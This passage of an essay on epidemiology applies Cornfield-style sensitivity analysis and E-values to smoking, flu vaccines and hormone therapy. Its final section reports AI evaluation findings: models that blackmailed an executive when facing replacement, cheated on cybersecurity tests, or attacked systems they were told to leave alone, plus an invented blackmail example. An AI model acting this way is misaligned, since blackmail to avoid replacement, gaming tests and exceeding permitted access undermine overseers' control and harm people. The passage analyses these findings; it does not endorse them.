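The region also affects smoking. *Bridging the clinical gaps*, a review of genetic markers for lung cancer, describes an analysis of 38,617 smokers that found an odds ratio of 1.33 between a variant in the region and smoking behaviour. Other large studies found that no region was more strongly associated with how much people smoke.

These links are far too weak to explain a ninefold risk ratio. By Cornfield's inequality, a factor can explain that ratio only if at most one non-smoker in nine has it. But the variant makes up 34% of the copies in the population, so about 56% of people carry at least one. (Hung and colleagues print 66%, apparently by mistake.) Even if every smoker carried the variant, it would be only about 1.8 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Having two copies also less than doubles the risk of lung cancer.

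The last section's correction used invented genotype shares and gave a distortion of 1.03. If each copy of the variant instead multiplies the odds of being a smoker by 1.33, the distortion is 1.04, though the 1.33 figure comes from differences among smokers. Nearly 60 independent variants of this strength, each making both smoking and lung cancer more likely, would have to exist to produce the whole association.

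Some descriptions of the 2008 findings make the variant sound more important than this. According to the US National Institutes of Health, the team that studied Icelandic smokers estimated that it explains 18% of lung cancer cases in smokers. Hung and colleagues estimated about 15% for all cases. These percentages are large because the variant is common. They are estimates of the share of cases that would not occur if nobody carried the variant, not of how much of the gap between smokers and non-smokers it explains. A variant equally common in both groups could contribute to many cancers without distorting the comparison.

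### Does the gene act through smoking?

A confounder has to affect the outcome by some route other than the exposure. If the variant causes lung cancer only by making people smoke more, it is not a confounder and does not even partly support Fisher's hypothesis.

Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011), in *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, argued that two risk variants affect lung cancer through smoking. In their data, each copy was associated with about one extra cigarette a day, and they thought this modest difference was enough to explain the variants' link with cancer.

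An analysis published the following year reached the opposite conclusion. Tyler VanderWeele, who later co-developed the E-value, and his colleagues combined four case-control studies and separated each variant's effect through the number of cigarettes smoked from the rest of its effect. For one variant, the odds ratio was 1.00 for the effect through the number smoked and 1.26 for the rest. About 2% to 3% of the extra risk ran through the amount smoked, and allowing for serious errors in the smoking records raised that share to at most 12.5%. *Role of Nicotine Dependence on the Relationship between Variants in the Nicotinic* used a measure of nicotine dependence instead and estimated the share at about 15% for one type of lung cancer.

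Hung and colleagues had found two other signs of a separate route. The variant had no detectable effect on head and neck cancers, which smoking also causes, but this is weak evidence because an extra cigarette a day would raise the risk of those cancers only slightly. The variant also seemed to raise the risk of lung cancer among people who had never smoked. This finding is more relevant, but they called the increase only "potential", and its p-value of 0.013 came from one of several subgroups.

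The number of cigarettes may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *New research explores role of genetics in smoking and lung cancer* (2012), a news article from the Harvard School of Public Health, VanderWeele suggests that carriers extract more nicotine and carcinogens from each cigarette. That would still be an effect of smoking, but counting cigarettes would miss it. The article calls Fisher "partially correct". That is true only if the variant also affects lung cancer risk by a route that doesn't involve smoke, and the evidence leaves this open. Either way, the researchers were clear that the genetic effects are "much too small" to explain away the effect of smoking on lung cancer.

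### Twins who differ in smoking

A critic could still propose a combination of many genes, most of them undiscovered. Comparing identical twins with fraternal twins tests the whole genotype at once. If genes strongly determined who got lung cancer, identical twins should both get it much more often than fraternal twins.

*Systematic review of the relationship between family history and lung cancer risk* describes two large studies that found no such pattern. Among almost 16,000 pairs of American male twins who were veterans of the Second World War, both twins died of lung cancer about three times as often as chance predicted in identical pairs, and four times as often in fraternal pairs. In a study of 44,788 Nordic pairs, when at least one twin in a male pair had lung cancer, both had it in 11% of identical pairs and 10% of fraternal pairs. Neither result supports a powerful gene, but the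 American study was imprecise. The interval for the ratio of its identical-twin figure to its fraternal-twin figure ran from 0.35 to 1.6, so the study could have missed a moderate genetic effect.

Pairs in which only one twin smoked provide a more direct test, because a difference in genotype cannot explain a difference in cancer between identical twins. Hjelmborg and colleagues (2017) made this comparison with Nordic twin registers, including Finland's. In identical pairs, the twin who had smoked developed lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of the twin who never had (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0). In fraternal pairs, the ratio was 5.0 (3.2 to 7.9). If genes had produced much of the association, the ratio should have been clearly lower in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs.

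The interval for identical twins is wide because there were so few of these cancers. Counts of 27 among the smokers and 5 among their non-smoking twins would give the same ratio and interval. The E-value is about 10 for the estimate but only 3.6 for the lower limit.

Identical twins can still differ in ways unrelated to their genes. *Smoking remains associated with education after controlling for social background* combined data from 18 groups of twins and found that the smoking twin in an identical pair had 0.19 fewer years of schooling among men and 0.17 fewer among women. In fraternal pairs, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.38 years. So some confounding remains in identical twins, but it's hard to see how two months of schooling could produce a fivefold difference in lung cancer.

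### A vaccine that seemed to work too early

Confounding was much stronger in studies of influenza vaccination. Many observational studies had found that vaccinated older people were much less likely than unvaccinated ones to die during the influenza season. But healthier people may have been more likely to get vaccinated.

Jackson and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* with a negative control, a comparison in which the exposure can have no effect. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 or over for eight years and compared death rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people before, during and after each influenza season. An influenza vaccine should not prevent deaths before influenza arrives, so any difference between the groups at that time must come from bias or chance.

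The difference was largest before the season, when vaccinated people had 0.39 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people, compared with 0.56 times during the season and 0.74 times afterwards. Chance is unlikely to explain the pre-season difference, because the confidence interval (0.33 to 0.47) is well below 1.

To find how strong the confounding must have been, we take the inverse of 0.39, which is 2.56, and apply the E-value formula:

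E = 2.56 + √(2.56 × 1.56) = 2.56 + 2.00 = 4.6

Because the vaccine wasn't responsible, this E-value describes real confounding. Differences in health between the two groups must have been associated with both vaccination and death by risk ratios of at least 2.56, and at least one of those ratios must have been 4.6 or higher.

A few people close to death are enough to create a confounder that strong. In an invented example, 1.5% of unvaccinated people and 0.1% of vaccinated people are terminally ill, perhaps because people in their last weeks rarely go out for a vaccination. In each of three equal periods, 60% of the terminally ill die, compared with 0.5% of everyone else, and the vaccine has no effect. The table shows the resulting risk ratios next to those that Jackson and colleagues found.

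| Period | Observed risk ratio of death (95% interval) | E-value | Risk ratio in the invented example, with a useless vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the influenza season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) | 4.6 | 0.40 |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) | 2.0 | 0.79 |

The bias fades because the terminally ill die, which leaves the two groups more alike. I chose the numbers to resemble the data, so they show only that the observed pattern could arise without any benefit from the vaccine, not that the vaccine was useless.

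Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records made the bias worse. When Jackson and colleagues did this, the vaccine looked even more protective in all three periods. This is probably because people with chronic illnesses see doctors often and get vaccinated more, which partly hides the bias from the very frail until the analysis adjusts for those illnesses. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* also found that adjustment increased the apparent benefit, among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, Canada. The benefit was again largest before the season. People who had stopped getting vaccinated had a higher risk of death (odds ratio 2.45), as we would expect if failing health made them stop.

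Better measurements could remove the bias. MDedge, a medical news outlet, describes a 2008 study from Seattle in which vaccination seemed to cut the risk of pneumonia by 40% before the influenza season. This effect disappeared almost entirely once the researchers controlled for frailty and illness, which could be measured but had been missing from the earlier analyses.

*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, reports two objections to this reading of the off-season results. Hak and colleagues suggested that some influenza circulates in the months around the season, so the vaccine might prevent deaths then too. But this cannot explain why the apparent benefit was larger before the season than during it. Nichol and colleagues correctly pointed out that many frail people do get vaccinated, but in the invented example the bias comes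 from the 1.5% who are closest to death, and vaccination could be common among other frail people.

The review also describes a study by Wong and colleagues that used an instrumental variable, something that changes people's chance of vaccination but is otherwise unrelated to their health. The off-season effect disappeared in that analysis, which supports the explanation that vaccinated people were healthier to begin with.

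The vaccine may still have some benefit. According to CIDRAP's *Fresh doubts, new support for flu shots for seniors*, a randomised trial in the Netherlands found 50% fewer confirmed cases of influenza among vaccinated participants, though only 23% fewer among those over 70. A later observational study in Navarra, Spain, *Enhanced Estimates of the Influenza Vaccination Effect in Preventing Mortality*, estimated that vaccination reduced deaths from all causes by 16%. If that were also the true effect in Jackson's cohort, confounding would have exaggerated the in-season result by a factor of 1.5 (0.84/0.56).

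### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Observational studies and a trial famously produced conflicting results on hormone therapy. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for two decades, the risk of coronary heart disease was 0.61 times as high in women taking hormones after menopause as in women who had never taken them (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). The E-value is 2.7 for the estimate and 2.2 for the confidence limit closer to 1.

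The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. In the final analysis, the women taking hormones developed coronary disease at 1.24 times the rate of those taking the placebo (1.00 to 1.54). A separate trial of oestrogen alone gave a ratio of 0.91 (0.75 to 1.12). Neither trial found the large benefit that the nurses' data had suggested.

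If confounding explained the whole conflict between the two studies over the combined treatment, it must have lowered a true ratio of 1.24 to 0.61, a distortion by a factor of 2.0, which corresponds to an E-value of 3.5. Confounding was plausible because women who took hormones tended to be better off and healthier, but the studies also differed in design. Many of the nurses had been taking hormones for years, whereas the trial followed women from the day they started. The trial's participants were also, on average, well past the menopause. The extra risk in the trial was highest in the first year, and a comparison made up mostly of long-term users would largely exclude that period.

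Hernán and colleagues (2008), in *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a series of trials, each comparing women who had just started the combined treatment with similar women who had not. The ratio was now 1.42 for the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). It was 0.84 among women within ten years of the menopause and 1.12 among the rest, although chance could explain this difference.

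The estimate of 0.96 and the trial's 1.24 differ by a factor of 1.3, which has an E-value of 1.9, and their confidence intervals overlap. Most of the original conflict therefore disappeared without any new information about the nurses' wealth or health. Counting the whole twofold gap as unmeasured confounding would be a mistake. Some of the change in the estimate may still reflect confounding of another kind, because women who keep taking a drug for years are often healthier than those who stop. Starting the comparison with new users avoids that problem.

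### Comparing many studies with trials

Famous reversals are a poor guide to how often observational studies go wrong, because studies that agree with later trials get less attention. Toews and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in a Cochrane review that combined 34 earlier reviews, each comparing observational studies with randomised trials of the same treatments. On average, the effect estimates from the two kinds of study differed by a factor of only 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15).

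This average is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about any single study. If confounding doubled the estimate for one treatment and halved it for another, the average would show no difference.

In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, whose results appeared in 2023, researchers used American insurance records to imitate 32 individual drug trials, matching each trial's patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the data allowed. The correlation between the results of the trials and the imitations was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. As with hormone therapy, much of the disagreement seems to come from slight differences in the questions studied.

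These results apply best to comparisons between patients who are all starting treatment, because they are already alike in many ways. Confounding is likely to be worse when researchers compare people who chose to get a vaccine with people who didn't, or smokers with non-smokers.

### The range of confounding

The table puts the three cases on the same scale by converting each distortion to an E-value.

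| Comparison | Distortion of the risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer, distortion by the 15q25 variant | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| Hormone therapy, gap remaining after the reanalysis | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Influenza vaccine and death, after the season | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| Influenza vaccine and pneumonia, before the season (2008 study) | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Hormone therapy, whole gap between the nurses and the trial | 2.0 | 3.5 |
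| Influenza vaccine and death, before the season | 2.6 | 4.6 |

Confounding at the upper end of this range could explain away many published results. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* collected 516 E-values from 87 papers and found medians near 2. By contrast, a ninefold risk ratio is 3.5 times the largest distortion in the table.

We cannot tell from three cases how common each degree of confounding is, and these three are not a random sample, since the influenza and hormone studies became well known because something had gone wrong with them. None of the three is an example of Poole's nightmare. Fisher proposed the genotype 50 years before anyone found the variant, and it proved far too weak. Epidemiologists already suspected that healthier people were getting vaccinated and taking hormones. In the one case where strong confounding is beyond reasonable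 doubt, researchers had suspected the right factor but had not measured it well enough.

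## Does a large E-value show that confounding is not the explanation?

A large E-value rules out weak confounders as the explanation, but it doesn't show that no strong ones exist. VanderWeele and Ding never claimed otherwise, but from 2019 to 2022 they and their critics argued in medical and epidemiological journals about whether the number helps readers judge confounding or falsely reassures them. The method was popular by then. In *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Sjölander and Greenland (2022) counted 1,431 citations of the paper that introduced it.

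### A transformed risk ratio

The E-value contains no new data, because anyone who knows the risk ratio can calculate it. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) point out in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* that the E-value is almost a linear function of the risk ratio. For risk ratios above about 2, it is very close to twice the ratio minus a half, or 7.3 for a ratio of 3.9 and 17.5 for a ratio of 9. Greenland, Poole and other critics made the same complaint. In Greenland's words, the E-value uses "no background or data information on confounders or prevalences".

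VanderWeele and colleagues accept that the E-value adds no information, but reply that a number's scale affects how well people understand it. If journals printed the hundredth root of every risk ratio, a ratio of 4 would appear as 1.014 and a ratio of 1.6 as 1.0047. Readers would have the same information, but most couldn't use it. Few people can work out in their heads that a risk ratio of 1.12 has an E-value of almost 1.5.

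In 2022 VanderWeele added that the critics' complaint would also count against Cornfield's argument, which started from only a risk ratio. He is right about the mathematics. Cornfield's group used the ratio itself, without even transforming it, as the threshold for the confounder's relative prevalence. But their argument also needed the premise that no known factor met the threshold. A researcher who reports an E-value without discussing which confounders are plausible has left out that premise. The critics' objection is a good one against such papers, but it isn't a reason to avoid the calculation.

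### Many weak confounders

Ioannidis and colleagues also worried that dozens of unknown confounders might together have a large effect, even if each was modest. Suppose that ten unmeasured factors are independent of one another within each group, that each is 1.3 times as common among exposed people, and that each multiplies the risk by 1.3. If 26% of exposed and 20% of unexposed people have a given factor, the 1959 equation gives its distortion as

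(1 + 0.26 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.3) = 1.078 / 1.06 = 1.017

Because the factors are independent, their distortions multiply, and ten factors produce a combined distortion of 1.017¹⁰, or 1.18. The combined distortion is larger if the factors are more common.

| Share of people with each factor | Distortion by one factor | Distortion by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of exposed, 20% of unexposed | 1.017 | 1.18 |
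| 65% of exposed, 50% of unexposed | 1.039 | 1.47 |
| 100% of exposed, 77% of unexposed | 1.056 | 1.73 |
| Bounding factor, whatever the shares | 1.056 | 7.2 |

Ten weak confounders could therefore explain many of the small associations that epidemiologists report, but not a strong one. Explaining a risk ratio of 2 would take about 41 factors of the first kind or 18 of the second, and explaining a ratio of 9 would take about 130 or 57. All of them would have to bias the result in the same direction, since factors that are more common among unexposed people would cancel some of the bias. Many would also overlap with variables the study had already measured. For this reason, Greenland argues that adjusting for strong confounders such as age and sex may considerably weaken whatever confounding remains.

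The last row shows why the E-value is hard to use when there are many confounders. The ten factors count as one confounder with 1,024 categories, and its links with the exposure and the outcome are both 1.3¹⁰, or 13.8. That is larger than the E-value of any risk ratio below 7.2, so a reader who knew both links exactly would conclude that the ten factors might explain a sevenfold risk. But in the first row they distort the ratio by only 18%. Both links depend on people who have all ten factors, and in the first row only one unexposed person in ten million does.

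### A factor that every exposed person has

The correction for a named confounder requires an estimate of how common the confounder is, whereas the E-value assumes the worst case, in which every exposed person has it. MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, urge researchers to pay particular attention to this assumption. Kaufman (2020) calls the conditions behind the E-value "rather bizarre", though he adds that its inventors have been open about them.

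The table shows how much the assumption matters. For each prevalence, it gives the ratio a confounder would produce if the strength of both its links equaled the E-value, and the strength both links would need to explain the whole association.

| Share of exposed people with the factor | Observed ratio 2: ratio produced at the E-value (3.4) | Observed ratio 2: links needed | Observed ratio 9: ratio produced at the E-value (17.5) | Observed ratio 9: links needed |
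|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 26 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 50 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 13 | 2.4 | 90 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 23 | 1.7 | 170 |

The E-value is valid despite its worst-case assumption, because a confounder whose links are both weaker than the E-value cannot explain the association, however common it is. But the assumption weakens the inference from a small E-value to a fragile result. When the E-value is 3.4, for example, a confounder found in a tenth of the exposed would need links of about 13 to explain the association. If the confounder is a single rare factor, a study may therefore be more robust than its E-value suggests.

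MacLehose and colleagues call it "irresponsible" to calculate E-values for known but unmeasured confounders, because the calculation ignores whatever made researchers suspect them. If researchers know roughly how common a confounder is, the ordinary correction for a named confounder is better. But many readers have only a published risk ratio and a suspicion of confounding. For them, an E-value is a reasonable first check, provided they don't stop there.

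### Too optimistic and too pessimistic

Ioannidis and colleagues fear that E-values make readers underestimate confounding, while Greenland and MacLehose's group fear that they make readers overestimate it. Sjölander and Greenland argue that both are right. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, 22% of whom had taken a non-aspirin anti-inflammatory drug in the year before their cancer diagnosis. During up to five years of follow-up, 3.9% were diagnosed with depression, anxiety or stress. The records included 14 other characteristics, such as age, cancer type and marital status. Sjölander and Greenland assumed that these were the only confounders, then left some or all of them out of the analysis to calculate exactly how much bias each omission caused.

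With all 14 characteristics included, the risk ratio for the drugs was 1.15. With none, it was 1.24, which has an E-value of 1.79, so confounding had inflated the ratio by a factor of only 1.08. But the true risk ratios linking the combined confounder to drug use and to psychiatric diagnosis were 9.93 and 261. Those values give a bounding factor of 9.6, and dividing 1.24 by it gives a lower bound of 0.13. By this calculation, the data could not rule out that the drugs prevented 87% of psychiatric diagnoses.

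The figure of 261 is so large because it is the product of 14 fairly ordinary effects. The largest is the effect of age, with the youngest patients having about 2.9 times the rate of the oldest. Multiplying the largest contrast for each characteristic in the published results gives about 258, and rounding can account for the difference. The product compares a divorced woman under 50 with advanced lung cancer, heart disease and no job, among other characteristics, to a married, white-collar man over 70 with early prostate cancer. Hardly any patients match the first description in every respect, so this contrast has little influence on the average. The characteristic most strongly linked to drug use, a musculoskeletal disorder (odds ratio 2.42), raised the rate of psychiatric diagnoses by only 4%.

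Someone who saw the E-value of 1.79 and assumed that no hidden confounder had links that strong would be badly wrong. But even someone who guessed the links correctly would badly misjudge the bias, because they would conclude that confounding might explain the whole association. Adjusting for the five most influential characteristics reduced the bias to less than 1%, but the lower bound was still 0.70 and did not rise above 1 until the analysis included 11 of the 14 characteristics.

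To address this problem, VanderWeele and colleagues had already suggested comparing broad groups of people instead of extreme individuals. Sjölander and Greenland agree that this might shrink the links by an order of magnitude, but they object that nobody can guess the links for a grouped version of an unmeasured variable. This is a fair criticism of the suggestion as practical advice, although they could have tested the suggestion on their own data by grouping patients and recalculating the links.

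The Swedish data are one example, so they don't show how often confounders with very strong links cause only a small bias. Rare, extreme confounders sometimes cause a large one. In the influenza vaccine studies, a small number of people close to death may have been enough to distort the risk ratio more than twofold.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their dispute suggests. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* concedes that the method works best when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when a study has adjusted for every known confounder and only unknown ones remain. Sjölander and Greenland accept this in principle, and they agree that a large E-value may be reason enough to move on to other problems when the concern is a single known confounder. But they doubt that such studies are common, because lifestyle, wealth and genes affect most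 of what epidemiologists investigate, and they seem to be right about this.

### Large compared with what?

The inventors of the E-value set no cut-off, so readers need something to compare it with. But researchers can change the E-value by choosing which levels of exposure to compare. If each extra unit of an exposure multiplies the risk by 1.1, the E-value for one unit is 1.4. For ten units the risk ratio is 2.6 and the E-value is 4.6, although both come from the same regression. VanderWeele and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the difference between weighing 300 pounds and 80 is more likely to affect health than the difference between 170 and 169. But people whose weights differ that much are also likely to differ in more of the ways that cause confounding, so readers need a larger E-value for the same reassurance.

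What a study adjusted for matters just as much. Adjusting for more variables can increase bias if it removes reasons for the exposure that don't affect the outcome and leaves those that do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients are frail and that frailty triples the risk of death. Half of the doctors are cautious and prescribe a useless drug to 5% of their healthy patients and 25% of their frail ones. The other half are keen and prescribe it to 75% of their healthy patients and 95% of their frail ones. Patients see either kind of doctor by chance.

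| | Frail among those who take the drug | Frail among those who don't | False risk ratio for the drug | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60% | 40% | 1.22 | 1.7 |
| Patients of cautious doctors | 83% | 44% | 1.42 | 2.2 |
| Patients of keen doctors | 56% | 17% | 1.59 | 2.6 |

Adjusting for the type of doctor produces a stronger association and a larger E-value, and all of the increase is bias. Statisticians call this bias amplification. Barrette, Higuera and Wherry (2024), in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*, simulated how E-values behave after two common forms of adjustment. They warn that researchers often assume that balancing two groups on measured characteristics also balances them on unmeasured ones. Researchers cannot test this assumption from a study's own data, and earlier work had found it false in realistic settings.

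The most practical suggestion is to compare the E-value with the associations of confounders that the study did measure. In 2021 GRADE, a working group that develops rules for rating medical evidence, proposed this for meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, by comparing the E-value for the average result with a measured "reference confounder". *How to report E-values for meta-analyses* supports the idea but argues that the comparison needs more careful interpretation and that an average can hide differences in confounding between studies. For example, if an exposure has no effect, and confounding multiplies the risk ratio by 1.69 in half of the studies and does not affect the rest, the average ratio is 1.3. Its E-value is 1.9, but each of the confounded studies has an E-value of 2.8.

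### Selection and measurement

An E-value deals only with confounding, but other errors can produce an association even when there is no confounder. Suppose that 10% of both exposed and unexposed people have a disease. Exposed people with the disease suspect that the exposure made them ill, so 80% of them join a study, compared with 40% of everyone else. Among participants, the risk is then 18% for the exposed and 10% for the unexposed. The risk ratio of 1.8 has an E-value of 3.0, and a search for a confounder of that strength would find nothing. Unequal measurement has a similar effect. If doctors detect 90% of cases among exposed people but only 60% among the unexposed, the observed risk ratio will be 1.5 even if the true risks are equal.

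Statisticians have tried to bring these errors into the calculation. One approach multiplies the bounds for several biases, and Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele published a version of it in 2021. In a simplified case, selection can inflate the risk ratio according to the same formula as confounding, and all four links are equal. The two bounding factors multiply, so we put the square root of the risk ratio into the E-value formula. For the ninefold ratio, that gives

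3 + √(3 × 2) = 5.4

Each link therefore has to be only 5.4, compared with 17.5 when confounding acts alone. For the Brazilian study of infant formula, the threshold falls from 7.3 to 3.4. Sjölander and Greenland suspect that bounds become even less informative as researchers add more biases, because each new bound is based on its own worst case.

*An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* takes a different approach. It reports a "G-value", the smallest gap between the estimate and the true causal effect that would overturn a finding, whether the gap comes from confounding, from patients dropping out of the study, or from both. In its example the G-value is 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points of risk. To judge whether a gap of that size is plausible, researchers can compare it with the change produced by adjusting for measured confounders, or with the bias in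 a negative control. This avoids the E-value's extreme categories and covers errors other than confounding, which the E-value does not. However, if the gap is plausible, the G-value does not show which source of error is responsible.

When researchers know how a bias arises, they can simulate it. *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* describes a study of body mass index and Parkinson's disease by Noyce and colleagues, who thought survival might have distorted their result because people have to live long enough to develop the disease. In simulations of this kind, investigators generate artificial people for whom the exposure has no effect, apply the suspected selection, and repeat this many times. They then check whether selection alone often produces an estimate like the real one.

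These methods can correct only for the errors that researchers think to include. According to *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, there is plenty of guidance on how to carry out a bias analysis but little on how to find the assumptions a study is likely to have violated.

The calculation also cannot detect selective reporting. If researchers report E-values only when they are large, the published ones will make observational research look more robust than it is. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* finds some evidence of this. E-values for confidence limits were somewhat larger in papers that reported them than in another analysis, which calculated E-values whether or not the original researchers had.

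### How researchers use E-values

The best evidence on how researchers use E-values is a survey by Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*. They looked for every paper up to the end of 2018 that cited the original E-value work and reported E-values for its own data, and found 87 papers with 516 E-values. Only 14 papers concluded that confounding was likely to threaten at least one of their main conclusions, and only 19 compared their E-values with the expected strength of confounders in their field.

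The size of the E-value seems to have had little influence on these judgements. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely. An E-value of 1.82 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.25, and ten weak confounders of the more common kind in the earlier example could produce a larger risk ratio than that. Kaufman considers the survey consistent with a "sadly cynical portrayal" of epidemiology as a field not dedicated to finding the best answers.

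The survey also compared 69 of these papers with papers from the same journal issues that did not report E-values. Of the comparison papers, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur, in their reply, find this troubling and think journals should require some form of sensitivity analysis. They also point out that the median E-value for the confidence limit was, as expected, higher where researchers thought confounding unlikely to matter (1.49) than where they thought it likely to matter (1.28). Nobody tested whether chance could explain that difference. At least a quarter of the results in the first group had an E-value of 1 for the limit, which means the confidence interval included the null value even before any allowance for unmeasured confounding.

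A poor discussion of confounding is better than none only if it makes readers more careful. In the matched set, 44 of the 69 papers with E-values stated that confounding was unlikely to affect their conclusions. The survey doesn't show that those 44 were wrong, but most of the reassurance had little support because so few papers compared their E-values to anything.

A later review, *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (2023), suggests that even researchers who use advanced causal methods still often don't mention the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Of 79 studies, 25 never mentioned it or a closely related assumption, 34 mentioned one without checking it, and 20 reported some attempt to check it. Eight of those 20 carried out a bias analysis.

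Some papers treat the E-value as a test of causation. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, on cannabis and birth defects, answers the objection about uncontrolled confounding by stating that E-values above 1.25 generally indicate causal effects. It also gives the E-value for tobacco and lung cancer as 9, though 9 is actually the risk ratio, and claims that many of its own E-values exceed this "gold standard". *Patterns of Cannabis- and Substance-Related Congenital General Anomalies in Europe* lists 64 E-values, all above its "threshold for causality" of 1.25 and 50 of them above 9. Four E-value estimates for one syndrome are infinite. An infinite E-value requires an infinite risk ratio, which even smoking does not produce, so these estimates are a reason to suspect the regression.

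*Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a class of diabetes drugs, uses the E-value more carefully. It found a hazard ratio of 0.85 for serious liver disease, with an E-value of 1.63 for the estimate and 1.16 for the confidence limit. It calls the robustness of the limit "only modest" and warns readers not to take the E-value as evidence of causality. It also names specific concerns, including that people who take these drugs may be more engaged with their health care.

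### E-values from language models

Software has made E-values easy to calculate since 2018, and language models can now also interpret them. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, published in March 2026, tested ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 11 associations that Costa later reused in a Bayesian model. These come from four published papers, on smoking and lung scarring, weight loss and back pain, Alzheimer's drugs and survival, and industrial pollutants and high blood pressure. Each language model received the exposure, the outcome, the measured confounders and the estimate, but not the E-value formula.

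ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 E-values correctly. DeepSeek's errors ranged from −0.01 to 0.23. For one Alzheimer's drug it gave about 1.58 instead of 1.39, as if the risk ratio had been 1.16 instead of 1.085. (The paper itself prints a formula that fails for ratios below 1. For a ratio of 0.80 it gives 1.2, although the paper's table has the correct value, 1.81.)

The models then had to decide whether unmeasured confounding was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain each association.

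| E-values | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.69 and 4.25 | Unlikely for both | Unlikely for both | Possibly for 3.69, unlikely for 4.25 | Possibly |
| 1.74 to 2.02 (five associations) | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| 1.32, weight loss and back pain | Possibly | Highly likely | Possibly | Possibly |
| 1.32 to 1.39, Alzheimer's drugs (three associations) | Highly likely for two, possibly for 1.39 | Highly likely | Highly likely | Possibly |

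The paper praises ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because their conclusions largely follow the size of the E-values. Its preference for them over the original researchers has some basis, since the researchers gave one verdict for all the associations in a study or, in the Alzheimer's paper, no clear verdict. The smoking paper, for instance, called confounding "not very plausible" for E-values from 1.83 to 3.69. But the critics warn against following the size of the number. Someone with no knowledge of medicine could reproduce all of Claude's verdicts with two cut-offs, one between 1.4 and 1.7 and another between 2.1 and 3.6.

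Gemini rated confounding as highly likely for an Alzheimer's result with an E-value of 1.39 but only possible for the back pain result, which had a lower E-value of 1.32. That ordering is defensible because the back pain study had adjusted for 12 characteristics, including earlier back pain, whereas the Alzheimer's study had no measure of disease severity, which could affect both treatment and survival. Two ratings are too few to show that Gemini's answers depended on these differences, and the study that tested the models had no independent measure of the confounding to check any model's answers against. Associations with known bias, such as the difference in deaths before the influenza season, would have made a better test.

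The models also had to name three possible confounders for each study. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all named disease severity for the Alzheimer's study, while ChatGPT named diet, sleep and stress. For the pollutants, Claude suggested how often people ate fish and where the fish came from, which an epidemiologist could look up or ask about. According to VanderWeele and Mathur, only 34 of the 87 papers in the survey named a specific unmeasured confounder.

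## How strong would an alternative explanation of AI misbehaviour have to be?

Cornfield's question also arises for some findings about how language models behave. Researchers place a model in a simulated office or computer network and report that it blackmailed an executive, cheated on a test or attacked systems it had been told to leave alone. Sceptics reply that the behaviour has an alternative explanation, which may or may not be a confounder. But a sensitivity analysis needs two rates to compare, and some of these findings don't depend on a comparison.

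For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Dividing the highest rate by the lowest gives a ratio of 1.8 and an E-value of 3.0. But those numbers describe the gap between two models, whereas the main finding was that every model cheated, and no ratio bears on that. (This E-value and the others below come from putting published percentages into VanderWeele and Ding's formula. They are not the testers' own figures.)

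### Four kinds of alternative explanation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model blackmails someone in 60 of 100 runs when it learns that a newer model will replace it, and in 6 of 100 runs when it doesn't. The risk ratio is 10 and the E-value is 19.5. The table lists four ways to explain these figures without accepting that threats of replacement generally lead the model to blackmail people.

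| Alternative explanation | How it could produce 60 against 6 | Does the ratio of 10 limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause of the condition and the behaviour | The emails in the threat runs were also more urgent, and urgency led to blackmail | Yes. Urgency must be at least 10 times as common in those runs and multiply blackmail by at least 10 |
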